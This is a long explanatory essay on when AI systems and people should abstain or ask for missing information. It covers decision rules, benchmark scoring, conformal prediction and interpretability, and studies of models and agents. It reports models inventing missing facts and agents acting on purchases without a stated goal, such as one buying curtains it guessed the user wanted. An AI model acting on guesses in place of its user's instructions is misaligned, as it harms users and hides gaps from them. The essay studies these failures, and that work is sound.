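C. K. Chow published the standard rule for abstaining in 1970. Suppose a wrong answer leads to a loss of 1, a right answer to no loss, and an abstention to a loss of 0.2. If the most probable answer has probability p, giving it has an expected loss of 1 − p. Answering is therefore at least as good as abstaining when

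1 − p ≤ 0.2, or p ≥ 0.8

If abstaining has a loss of *a*, the system should answer when *p* is at least 1 − *a*. With two possible answers, the more probable one has a probability of at least 0.5, so a system never gains by abstaining if *a* is 0.5 or more. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, point out that Chow assumed the true probabilities were known, and that *a* is hard to set because it depends heavily on the context.

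The 80% rule also treats all mistakes as equally bad, but some are worse than others for the doctor deciding whether to treat an infection. Suppose a specialist can always tell whether a patient is infected, and consulting one adds 4.5 to the loss. The specialist will treat only infected patients, so a referral has an expected loss of 4.5 + 10p, where p is the chance of infection. This is lower than the loss from treating or waiting when p is between 5% and 55%, so the doctor should refer patients in that range, where perfect information is worth more than 4.5. The 80% rule would declare a patient with a 20% chance of infection healthy, when the doctor should refer them. It would abstain on a patient with a 60% chance, who should get treatment at once.

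### Fewer answers, fewer errors

A higher threshold prevents mistakes but leaves more cases unanswered. Take a calibrated model that sees 1,000 patients. It has 95% confidence in its answer for 400 of them, 85% for 300, 70% for 200 and 55% for 100. With Chow's losses of 1 and 0.2, the results are:

| Minimum confidence for answering | Patients answered | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers | Total loss |
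|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 170 | 17.0% | 170 |
| 70% | 900 | 125 | 13.9% | 145 |
| 80% | 700 | 65 | 9.3% | 125 |
| 90% | 400 | 20 | 5.0% | 140 |

The total loss is lowest at 80%, as Chow's rule predicts. A hospital that cannot estimate the loss from abstaining can set a target based on error rate or specialist capacity instead. If it accepts a 10% error rate, the model can answer for 700 patients. If its specialists can see only 100 patients, the model has to answer for the other 900, and 13.9% of those answers will be wrong.

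Chow's rule needs calibrated confidence. If the model assigned 80% confidence to the 200 patients on whom it is right 70% of the time, it would answer for them too, and the total loss would rise to 145. A limit on referrals only requires the model to rank patients correctly by confidence, because the hospital can refer the 100 with the lowest confidence whatever the exact figures are.

### Tests that reward guessing

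Chow's rule never favours abstaining if an abstention counts as badly as a wrong answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that most tests of language models have this flaw. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine marked every answer right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a model asked for a stranger's birthday does better on average by naming a random date, which has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, than by admitting ignorance. Developers use these scores to choose between models and training methods, and Kalai and colleagues argue that this selects for guessing over time.

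They propose to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. If a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, the expected score from answering with confidence p is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero exactly when p, the probability of being correct, is greater than the threshold t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. A penalty of 4 gives Chow's threshold of 80%. Error penalties are an old idea, and some school examinations use them. The new part is telling the model the penalty, so that it can guess only when guessing is harmless.

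*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tried this on four models with 4,326 factual questions. It also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The table gives average scores per question.

| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with safeguard | Stated penalty of 1, alone | Stated penalty of 1, with safeguard |
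|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard, even though it reduced false answers in every model. Penalizing errors would reverse that decision, and much of the reversal comes from the penalty itself, since the safeguard raised every model's score even when the researchers deducted a point for errors without telling the model. Telling models about the penalty did help those without the safeguard, raising GPT-5's score, for example, from 0.05 to 0.18. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the safeguard would have scored higher by never answering. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely specify a confidence threshold, so a model that abstains well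 under stated rules may not do so in ordinary use.

Critics have questioned whether scoring explains this much. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) observes that guessing always helps on multiple-choice tests, but helps on open questions only if the model has some information about the answer. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that the 2025 paper gives both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes, but has no experiment that separates them. A model might invent birthdays because its training never taught it which ones it doesn't know, in which case it would invent them however the tests were scored.

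*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) goes further and claims that rewarding abstention cannot work, because a language model has no means of detecting that an answer lacks support. On this view, "I don't know" is just a string of words that the model learns to produce in certain contexts. This claim is too strong, because networks contain usable information about their own accuracy, as the work on internal activity showed, and a learned pattern is a good reason to abstain if it reliably accompanies wrong answers. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a moderate reward for abstaining during training and reports significantly fewer wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The critics are right, however, that a reward cannot create information the model lacks. If a model is in the same internal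 state when it recalls a birthday as when it invents one, no scoring system can teach it to withhold only the invented ones. Stating a penalty in the prompt may also have no effect. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 models on 1,273 medical questions and found no abstentions, whatever the penalty.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says false answers are not inevitable, because a model can always abstain. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. These claims are compatible because the proof counts any mismatch with the correct output as a hallucination, including "I don't know" when the question has an answer. A model that always abstains never says anything false, but it also fails every question it could have answered.

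### Abstention as suspended judgement

The claim that abstention is only another learned output also raises the question of whether classifiers that abstain do anything like suspending judgement, a question Schuster (2025) takes up in *Abstaining machine learning*. Philosophers usually treat suspended judgement as a third attitude to a question, alongside believing a proposition and disbelieving it.

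She distinguishes two reasons for abstaining. In outlier abstention, the case is too unlike the training data, as when a dog-breed classifier is given a picture of a cat. In ambiguity abstention, more than one answer seems likely, perhaps because a dog has the coat of one breed and the build of another. The uncertainty is typically epistemic in outlier cases and aleatoric in ambiguous ones.

Schuster also distinguishes two designs. An attached system has a separate part that decides whether to abstain, either before the classifier runs or afterwards, typically by comparing the classifier's confidence with a threshold. A merged system is trained with abstention as one of its outputs. Developers can label some training pictures "abstention", or they can keep the original labels and assign a small loss, such as 0.2, whenever the system abstains.

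She prefers merged systems for three reasons:

- An attached system answers "Which breed is this?" and then a second question, "Is that answer certain enough?" Its abstention responds to the second question, whereas suspended judgement is a response to the first. In a merged system, abstention is a direct response to the question about the breed.
- A merged system learns when to abstain, while an attached one usually follows a threshold that a programmer set. Schuster therefore regards merged abstention as more autonomous.
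- A merged system can link its abstention to features of the input. In one experiment she describes, researchers gave 10% of the training pictures random labels and marked those pictures with a smudge. The system learned to abstain on smudged pictures, and a heat map of the areas that had influenced it highlighted the smudge. An attached system can report only that its confidence was too low.

The first reason depends on the claim that an attached system has already settled the question by the time it abstains, but it is possible to have a best guess without having made up one's mind. A doctor may think infection is the most likely diagnosis but withhold a diagnosis because the evidence is too weak, and most people would call that suspending judgement.

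Even if merged systems resemble suspended judgement more closely, they may not make better decisions. With an abstention loss of 0.2, the best rule a merged system can learn is to answer only when it is at least 80% confident, and an attached system can follow the same rule by using a threshold. If specialists become busier and the loss rises to 0.3, the hospital can immediately lower an attached system's threshold to 70%, but it would have to retrain a merged one. Training with an abstention loss also teaches a system to decline where its training examples were confusing. It doesn't directly teach the system about outliers, which by definition were not among those examples. A smudge is also a poor reason to abstain on an otherwise clear picture, just as asthma was a poor reason to send a patient home.

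### Answering only when every rule agrees

Both designs can make mistakes. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) describes a kind of learning that makes none in simple cases. The program may decline to answer, and each time it does, it is then given the right answer.

Suppose exactly one of eight foods gives a patient an allergic reaction, and always does so. For each meal, the program has to predict whether the patient will react:

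1. It keeps a list of the foods that could still be the cause.
2. If the meal contains every food on the list, it predicts a reaction. If the meal contains none of them, it predicts no reaction.
3. If the meal contains only some of them, the program abstains, observes what happens, and crosses off the foods that the result rules out.

The program answers only when all the remaining hypotheses agree, so it is never wrong as long as the true one is on the list. When they disagree, it abstains, and the result rules out at least one of them, so with eight hypotheses it can abstain at most seven times. It abstains all seven times if each meal contains a single suspect and proves harmless, but only three times if each meal contains half of the remaining suspects. A program that went with the majority of the remaining hypotheses would never abstain and would make at most three mistakes.

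The same method works for the circles and squares. A program that keeps both rules will sort red circles and blue squares but abstain on the first blue circle, while one that picks a single rule will sort the blue circle without indicating a problem.

The guarantee fails if the true hypothesis was never on the program's list. Suppose the patient is really reacting to a pill, which the list doesn't include. After several coincidences, peanuts may be the only hypothesis left, and the program will then predict no reaction to a meal without peanuts, even if the patient takes the pill with it. If later results rule out peanuts too, the empty list will show that something was wrong from the start, but only after the program has made the mistake.

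The program may also have to abstain an impractical number of times. If the food causes a reaction only some of the time, the program has to estimate a probability. A standard statistical bound requires 185 observations to estimate each probability within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, learning one person's date does not narrow down anyone else's, so the program would have to abstain once for every person in the world.

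### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, guarantees a rate of success without a list of hypotheses. It returns a set of answers instead of one. To get sets that contain the truth 95% of the time, a hospital could proceed as follows:

1. Take 99 patients whose records played no part in training, and note the probability that the model gave to each patient's true condition.
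2. Give each patient a score of 1 minus that probability, so that a high score means the truth surprised the model.
3. Find the 95th smallest score. Say it is 0.85.
4. For a new patient, include every answer whose score would be 0.85 or less, which means every answer with a probability of at least 15%.

A patient with a 3.4% chance of infection gets the set "healthy". A patient with a 20% chance gets "infected or healthy", which amounts to declining to answer. If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, their score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The score therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, in which case the set contains the correct answer. This holds even if the model is uncalibrated or inaccurate, though a bad model will produce many sets that include both answers.

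The 95% is an average over all patients. If 50 of every 1,000 patients are over ninety, the sets could miss the correct answer for all 50 and contain it for everyone else, and the average would still be 95%. Single answers can also be wrong more than 5% of the time. If half of the patients get a set with both answers, which cannot be wrong, all the errors fall on the other half, and up to 10% of the single answers could be wrong.

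The hospital could repeat the procedure using only the records of patients over ninety, but it has 12 and would need at least 19 to guarantee 95%. With so few, it can keep the guarantee only by including both answers for every patient of that age.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Limits of Distribution-Free Conditional Predictive Inference* why no useful method can promise, for every possible population, that its predictions will include the right answer 95% of the time for each individual patient. If the inputs are precise measurements, no earlier patient exactly matches the new one, so the method can't rule out from the records that patients with exactly these measurements are unlike everyone else. To allow for that when predicting a number, such as days until recovery, it would need ranges that are infinitely wide on average.

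Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker guarantee, 95% success within every group that makes up at least 5% of patients. A hospital can achieve this by requiring 99.75% success overall. The method then fails for at most 0.25% of patients, so even if every failure falls in one such group, the failures affect at most 5% of that group. Barber and colleagues proved that no method that works for every population can do much better than this crude solution, which produces very wide ranges.

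### Recognising unfamiliar cases

Conformal prediction also assumes that new patients come from the same population as earlier ones. A system could check each patient and abstain on any who look different. Ruggieri and Pugnana call this novelty rejection and mention a medical model that abstains on patients younger than those in its training data. Systems usually do this by estimating how common such inputs were during training and abstaining if they were rare. This method would abstain on the woman of ninety-three, but not on a patient with a new disease whose age, temperature and blood tests all look ordinary.

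Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that a program trained only on familiar cases cannot, in general, learn to detect unfamiliar ones from every possible source. One obstacle is that familiar and unfamiliar cases can look the same. If a fever of 39°C can come either from the usual infections or from a new virus, a detector that has only the temperature must treat the two patients alike, so it will either miss the new virus or raise a false alarm about the usual infection. Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which detection is learnable. Developers therefore have to assume something about how unfamiliar cases will differ, and the detector may fail if they are wrong.

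### Whether any system can always know

These limits suggest a general argument:

1. To know that its information is insufficient, a system needs a signal, some difference in its input or internal state between cases where the information is sufficient and cases where it is not.
2. What the signal indicates has to come from earlier cases or from assumptions.
3. Some cases fall outside both.
4. Therefore, no system can always know when its information is insufficient.

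The thermostat with the stuck sensor had no signal that its reading was unreliable, so it had to respond as if the sensor worked. A circuit that checks the sensor would provide that signal, but the circuit may break too. A second circuit could check the first, but any real device has a last circuit that nothing checks.

A system that always abstains never answers on insufficient information, but it also abstains when it has enough, so it does not distinguish the two cases. Similarly, when a person adds "I may be missing something" to every opinion, the remark is correct, but listeners cannot use it to tell which opinions rest on too little information.

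The third premise is the weakest. It fails for Huang and colleagues' logic problems, where the rules determine what is possible and a program can always check whether it has enough information. The conclusion therefore has to be restricted to tasks where surprises are possible, such as medicine or answering questions from the public. The premise is hard to deny for those tasks, because denying it would mean claiming that someone had already anticipated everything that could go wrong.

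Even then, the argument shows only that some failures are unavoidable, not that they are common. A system could still recognise insufficient information in 999 cases out of 1,000. For a stable population, conformal prediction and the Good–Turing estimate can both give a rough failure rate, although they don't identify which cases will fail. A hospital can use that rate to decide how many patients a specialist should check.

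The argument applies to people as well as machines. The doctor who did not know about the patient's trip had no more reason to hesitate than a doctor whose patient had stayed at home. People may get more signals than a model does, including from other people, but a doctor and a nurse can still miss something that neither has thought of.

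## Whether people and models notice that information is missing

People can easily overlook missing information, as the doctor did with the patient's trip. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) argue in *The illusion of information adequacy* that people assume they know enough to judge a situation because they rarely stop to consider what they might be missing. In one of their examples, a driver honks at a car that has stopped at a junction for no apparent reason, then sees a mother with a pushchair crossing in front of it.

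### One side of a school merger

Gehlbach and colleagues tested this idea on 1,261 American adults, who read an article online about an invented school whose water supply was running out. The school could stay where it was and hope for rain, or merge with another school, and both options had risks. A control group of 252 people read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. Another 503 read only the neutral point and the arguments for merging, and 506 read only the neutral point and the arguments for staying separate. These two groups had no way of knowing that the article left anything out.

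| | Read both sides | Read only the case for merging | Read only the case for staying separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended merging | 55% | about 88% | about 23% |
| Rated their own competence to decide (out of 1) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Expected share of other people who would agree | 62% | 68% | 65% |

Participants also rated whether the information was sufficient, relevant, believable, important and trustworthy. The average rating was 0.69 out of 1, and people who had read half the arguments gave ratings within about 0.02 of those from people who had read them all. The people who had read half were also more confident in their recommendation, at 71 out of 100 compared with 65 for the control group.

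About half of the people in each one-sided group then read the arguments they had missed. Gehlbach and colleagues wrongly expected first impressions to persist. Although most people kept their original recommendation (64% of those who had first read the case for merging and 68% of the others), enough changed their minds that 52% now recommended merging, close to the control group's 55%. Average confidence fell from 71 to 67. These participants used the missing information once they had it, so their difficulty was in noticing that it was missing. Gehlbach and colleagues suspect that people would change their minds less readily about a real controversy on which they already had strong opinions.

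The adequacy rating is a crude measure, because an article can be just as relevant and believable with half its arguments missing, but more direct questions gave a similar result. In every group, the average rating was around two-thirds of the scale for understanding enough of the key details and around half for having unanswered questions. People who had not been offered a second article said they were fairly curious to read one, at 70 out of 100 on average. People suspected that there was more to know, but their suspicion was no stronger when more was missing.

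The one-sided groups were not clearly wrong to be more confident. The other side's arguments increase the weight of the evidence but make its balance more even. Suppose each argument doubles the odds in favour of its side. Three arguments for merging turn even odds into 8 to 1, and three against turn them back to even, so a reader who has seen both sides should be less confident. If the one-sided readers made a mistake, it was to ignore how the writer may have selected the arguments. If the writer would have listed three advantages of merging whether or not merging was wise, the list is no evidence either way, and the odds should stay even.

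Gehlbach and colleagues acknowledge that their result may seem obvious, since the participants could not have known about the other arguments. They reply that people are often in the same position in real life. A reader of an article that mentions only the benefits of a merger could still wonder about the drawbacks, because most large changes have some, even if the article gives no sign of what they are.

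### A gap in memory and an absent fact

People are better at judging what they have in memory. If you cannot remember the capital of Australia, you may still feel sure that you would recognise it in a list. Psychologists call this a feeling of knowing. Joseph Hart introduced the usual test of it in 1965:

1. Ask people general-knowledge questions.
2. When they cannot recall an answer, ask whether they would recognise it.
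3. Give them a multiple-choice test on the questions they could not answer.

When people cannot recall an answer, they are more likely to recognise it later if they expected to, so their expectation is some guide to what they remember, though far from a perfect one. *The Illusion of Knowing in Metacognitive Monitoring* reviews research in which people believed they had understood a text when they had not, or overestimated how many word pairs they would remember. These mistakes are typical of judgements made just after studying, while the material is still in working memory.

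The two findings are compatible because participants in the feeling-of-knowing test are asked for a specific fact. Someone asked for the capital of Australia searches their memory and may recall the first letter or feel that the answer is familiar. Participants in the merger experiment had no such prompt. If they had been asked to name a drawback the article mentioned, those who had read only the benefits would probably have realised at once that they could not. Likewise, a doctor who has not found out whether the patient has travelled realises this immediately when asked.

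A feeling of knowing is therefore little help with facts that a person has never learned and has not thought to ask about. It can prompt a doctor to look up a half-remembered dose, but not alert the doctor that the patient has just come back from abroad.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Some language models have an internal signal that resembles a feeling of knowing. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked two small Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into many patterns, only a few of which are active at once. One pattern was active almost only after known names, and another almost only after unknown ones. "Michael Jordan"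 activated the first pattern, and the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated the second. The second pattern was also active more often for songs released after the models' training data ended.

Ferrando and colleagues then changed the strength of these patterns to test whether they affected the models' answers. When they strengthened the "unknown" pattern in the smaller model, it declined almost every question, including one about a famous basketball player. When they removed the pattern, the model declined far less often. Strengthening the "known" pattern led it to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. These effects occur partly because some components of the network retrieve facts by attending to the name in the question, and the "unknown" pattern reduces that attention.

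A third pattern gave some warning of mistakes. Among questions that a model had answered, Ferrando and colleagues found that this pattern was usually stronger just before wrong answers. In a random pair of one wrong and one right answer, it would be stronger before the wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In ordinary text, the same pattern was active in sentences about undisclosed or unexplained facts, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. The model therefore often answered even when the pattern could have served as a warning. When the researchers asked whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unfamiliar names.

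Anthropic has found something similar in a larger model. Its *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones and determine whether the model answers or replies that it lacks the information. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, Claude declined unfamiliar questions by default, and "known entity" circuits could override this, sometimes incorrectly. For example, a model might answer a question about a person's birthday because it has read a great deal about that person, even if it has never read the birthday.

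Ferrando and colleagues caution that their signal may be specific to recalling facts and does not imply other kinds of self-knowledge. Something in the question has to trigger the signal, as with the feeling of knowing. An unfamiliar name can trigger it, but a request for a laptop that leaves out the budget may contain only familiar words. To notice that the budget is missing, a model needs some representation of what a good recommendation depends on.

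### Noticing, saying and acting

A model can fail to deal with missing information at any of three points:

- It may not notice the gap, meaning that nothing inside it distinguishes this case from one with enough information.
- It may notice the gap but not mention it.
- It may mention the gap but carry on as if the information were there.

A change in instructions or rewards may be enough if the model already notices the gap, but not if it doesn't.

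*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured whether models decline to give a definite answer when they should. It tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some questions had no known answer, some contained a false assumption, and others left out a necessary fact. For example, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't give the dog's weight. A response counted as abstention if it expressed uncertainty, asked for clarification or pointed out the problem.

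Results ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answers to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Within the Llama family, models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally often. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that the extra training reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where this training most improves accuracy. Letting one of the reasoning models reason for longer made its answers more accurate but did not help it abstain, and sometimes made it abstain less.

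The models often invented the missing fact. They also expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that rewards for correct answers teach models to answer definitely, much as tests that give no credit for "I don't know" may do. But doubt in the reasoning is weak evidence that a model has noticed that a particular fact is missing. One of the two reasoning models, which was trained to write "Wait" and criticise its own work, also "abstained" on more questions that it could have answered when the researchers counted doubts in its reasoning as abstentions.

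*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models can recognize internally when a problem is unsolvable but often fail to abstain. AbstentionBench provides similar evidence. When Kirichenko and colleagues changed the instructions to describe the situations in which a model should not answer, abstention increased without a significant rise in needless abstentions. They think this does not cure a basic inability to reason about uncertainty. But a model that could not distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions at all would have abstained more on both, so at least some of the failure came from not acting on a distinction the models could already make.

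The models in AbstentionBench, which included GPT-4o and o1, are now old. The paper's finding about reasoning also rests mainly on two pairs of models, and the results for o1 were mixed when the researchers varied how much it reasoned. The finding is better evidence about one way of training reasoning models than about reasoning in general.

### Checking whether the text is sufficient

Asking a model whether it has enough information tests whether it notices that something is missing, separately from whether it can answer the question. *Knowing What's Missing* (Jain and Garimella, 2025) describes earlier work on this by Joren and colleagues. A model that answers wrongly from a set of documents may have misused them, or they may not have contained the answer. Joren and colleagues call documents "sufficient context" when they contain enough to answer the question, and found that language models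 could often identify sufficient context when asked.

Jain and Garimella think that asking a model directly whether a passage contains enough information works less well when the answer requires an inference. In one of their examples, a passage says that a scheme lets local authorities keep part of the business rates. A model labeled the passage insufficient for answering a question about the scheme's purpose because it did not state a purpose explicitly. Models can also give inconsistent judgments. The same model was given an article about Metallica's 2004 earnings and asked what the band made from its tour, and it labeled the article insufficient on one run and sufficient on another.

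Their alternative is to ask what is missing, and then check:

1. A small model reads the question and the text five times and describes any missing information each time.
2. A program picks the description that is most similar in meaning to the others.
3. A larger model, GPT-4o, looks for that information in the text. If it finds it, the text counts as sufficient, and if not, as insufficient.

This method was more accurate than two simpler ones on nine of eleven sets of questions. On questions about BBC articles, it was right 79% of the time, compared with 64% and 67%. It did worse on the other two sets, scoring 58% on one of them, compared with 78% for a direct question. The passages in that set are relevant but lack the specific fact needed, and GPT-4o had instructions to accept reasonable inferences, so it may have accepted related information in place of the missing fact. The method also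 uses six model calls for each question, so some of its advantage may come from the extra computation.

Jain and Garimella first removed questions that GPT-4o could answer without reading the text, which eliminated more than half of two large question sets. The model had all the information it needed for those questions from training, even if the text was insufficient. In such cases, a system that checked only the documents would search for information it already had.

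A model may correctly judge that information is missing without changing what it does. Jain and Garimella cite a study by Fan and colleagues in which reasoning models noticed early on that a premise was missing but did not commit to that conclusion. The models kept trying to solve the impossible problem and produced much longer responses.

### Half a medical message

In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 conversations from HealthBench, a collection of health questions for testing models. Four models then replied. A response passed if it acknowledged that information was missing, expressed suitable uncertainty or asked a question, and failed if it answered confidently as if the message were complete.

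Other language models graded the responses. The table gives the share that failed, first with GPT-5.5 as the only judge and then as the average of three judges, excluding the judge from the same company as the model being graded.

| Model | GPT-5.5 as judge | Judges from other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 16% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28% | 33% |

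GPT-5.5 comes second when it grades itself and third when the others grade it. This is partly because GPT-5.5 was the most lenient judge overall, but judges still tended to favour models from their own company after Afrasyab adjusted for leniency. Two independent doctors graded a sample of 50 responses without knowing which model had written them. One doctor passed 52% and the other 70%, while the four model judges passed between 66% and 84% of the same responses. The failure rates in the table may therefore be too low, although the doctors disagreed on a quarter of the responses. One may have wanted the model to ask before giving any advice, while the other may have accepted conditional advice with a warning.

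The deletions were also crude. Afrasyab found that of the 33 different messages behind the doctors' sample, 24 stopped in the middle of a word, 14 could still be answered, and 7 were requests for rewriting or administrative help. A model is not wrong to give a definite answer to a request that is still answerable. When Afrasyab kept only the medical questions that lacked necessary information, Claude Opus 4.8 still failed least often and Gemini 3.5 Flash most often. But with 50 conversations, a 6% failure rate is only three responses, and most differences between the models could be due to chance. Afrasyab was the study's only author, classified the deletions himself, and founded the company that paid for the study.

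A model can notice that information is missing without acting on it. When a message about cocaine broke off after "Is doing only 1 line of coke s", Gemini 3.5 Flash replied that the question seemed to have been cut off, guessed the rest and gave a confident answer. The judge failed the response, although Afrasyab says a doctor might accept such a reply if the advice was suitably conditional. In another case, a message ended at "I'd like", before the user had asked for anything, and Grok 4.3 interpreted the user's cholesterol results and made a recommendation.

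Afrasyab used a multiple-choice test, which did not need a judge. The models answered 92 to 96% of medical examination questions correctly. Afrasyab then removed the description of the patient, added a "not enough information" option, and told the models to choose it if it was the best answer. They still picked a diagnosis or treatment 10 to 20% of the time. Some of those questions may have been answerable without the description. Nearly all the questions in a second collection seem to have been.

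### A task that reads "xxxx"

Software agents, models that carry out a series of actions, can fail to act on an even more obvious gap. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents partway through tasks in a simulated household, a simulated science laboratory and an online shop. They replaced the task description with "xxxx" and left everything else unchanged, including the record of earlier actions. They then asked the model to choose its next action or ask the user a question. Each of five models responded ten times to 400 such situations.

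The first figure in each table cell is the share of responses in which the model took an ordinary action instead of asking about the task. The figure in brackets is the share of those actions that came with an explicit acknowledgement that the task was missing or unclear.

| Model | Household | Laboratory | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81% (3%) | 37% (1%) | 95% (1%) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73% (92%) | 42% (95%) | 96% (96%) |
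| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88% (85%) | 92% (36%) | 93% (73%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 99% (93%) | 92% (69%) | 92% (49%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 92% (96%) | 92% (50%) | 99% (44%) |

In the shop, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acknowledged that information was missing but acted anyway in 920 of its 1,000 responses. In all 920, the action depended on what the user wanted. In one response, Qwen3.5-Plus noted that the goal was not stated, then inferred that the user must have wanted grey curtains because the model had just selected grey, and bought them.

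GPT-5.6 Sol hardly ever acknowledged the gap when it acted, but it may still have noticed it. Its visible analysis was typically about 106 characters long, compared with about 3,056 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which left little room to mention the gap. Liu and colleagues point out that their labels, which GPT-5.4 assigned, describe what a model expressed and cannot measure private awareness.

Acting without knowing the goal was not always a mistake, since an agent that opens a cupboard may learn something useful whatever its task is. Among the household actions that Qwen3-8B took after acknowledging that the goal was missing, only 48% depended on that goal. The earlier actions also gave some clues to the task, so an agent could sometimes make a reasonable guess. A guess is harder to justify when the next step is a purchase and the agent can ask the user.

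The models acted more often when the next step was obvious. In the household setting, GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 99.7% of its responses in situations such as having picked up an object and reached a closed container, but in only 28.9% when it still had to choose an object or destination. The models seem to have relied on the obvious next step in place of the missing instruction.

Training may encourage this. Developers often train agents on recorded demonstrations, which an agent can match equally well by doing what the task requires or by doing what usually comes next, as with the circles and squares. Liu and colleagues trained seven models on such demonstrations and found that the models' attention shifted from the task description toward the current situation as training went on. The researchers then replaced the task with one for which the recorded action was wrong. In most settings, models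 with more training were more likely to take that action anyway.

Teaching a model to state its task first did not ensure that it followed the task. After such training, Qwen3-8B correctly wrote that two phones belonged in the safe, but then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. A more successful method compared how well each recorded response fitted its own task with how well it fitted a similar one, and penalised the model if training reduced the difference. This raised Qwen3-8B's average success on new kinds of task from 42.5% to 47.6%.

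### Different tests for people and models

Comparing these failure rates with the results of the merger experiment does not show whether people or models are worse at noticing gaps. Participants in the merger experiment rated an article and had to recommend one of two options without being able to ask for more information first, while the models in the medical and placeholder experiments could ask. Many of the gaps the models faced were also conspicuous, such as a word that stopped halfway or a task that read "xxxx". A person would probably notice those too, whereas nothing in the one-sided article looked incomplete. An adequacy rating of 0.69 and a failure rate of 28% also measure different things.

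The studies also don't show that people and models fail for the same reason. About a third of the merger participants who then read the missing arguments changed their minds, which suggests that those people had not already taken the arguments into account. Several of the models, by contrast, wrote that the task was missing and carried on. People may also do this, as when an employee starts on unclear instructions to avoid bothering the boss, but the merger experiment gave participants no chance to point out a gap and continue anyway.

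A fair comparison would give people and models the same messages and the same opportunity to ask a question. Some messages would read naturally but lack one necessary fact, such as the weight of a pet owner's dog. Others would be complete, to distinguish participants who notice gaps from those who object to every message. The researchers would record separately whether each person or model mentioned the gap and what they did next. They could then ask those who had said nothing whether any information was missing.

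## Asking questions and deciding when to stop

A model that detects it has not been given a dog's weight can ask for it. Most real tasks have many things to ask about, and each question takes someone's time, so a person or a model has to choose which question to ask and when to stop asking and act.

### Expected information gain

Suppose someone is thinking of a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle, and each is equally likely. The entropy is 2 bits, because two questions that each halve the list will always identify the animal. The expected information gain of a question is the entropy before it minus the average entropy after the answer.

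If the shark belongs to one of the many species that bear live young, "Does it lay eggs?" splits the animals two and two. Either answer leaves two animals, or 1 bit of entropy, so the gain is 1 bit. "Does it have gills?" splits them one and three. A yes has a 1/4 chance and leaves no entropy, while a no has a 3/4 chance and leaves three animals, or log₂ 3 (about 1.58) bits. The average entropy left is 1.19 bits, so the gain is 0.81 bits.

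If answers are always correct, the expected gain of a yes-or-no question is H(p), where p is the chance of a yes and H is the entropy formula given earlier. It is highest when yes and no are equally likely. If the person answering makes a mistake with probability ε, the gain falls to

H(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H(ε)

With one wrong answer in ten, the question about eggs gains only 0.53 bits and the one about gills 0.41.

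### Informative questions and useful ones

Suppose the animal is in a bay and a swimmer has to decide whether to go in. Staying out leads to a loss of 10, swimming with the shark to a loss of 100, and swimming with any of the others to no loss. With a 25% chance of a shark, swimming has an expected loss of 25, so the swimmer should stay out.

A swimmer who can ask whether the animal has gills will stay out only if it is the shark. This lowers the average loss from 10 to 2.5, so the question is worth 7.5. If the swimmer asks whether it lays eggs instead, a yes makes it safe to swim, but a no leaves the shark and the dolphin, and the swimmer should stay out. Averaged over both answers, the loss is 5, so this question is worth 5.

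| Question | Expected information gain | Value to the swimmer |
|---|---|---|
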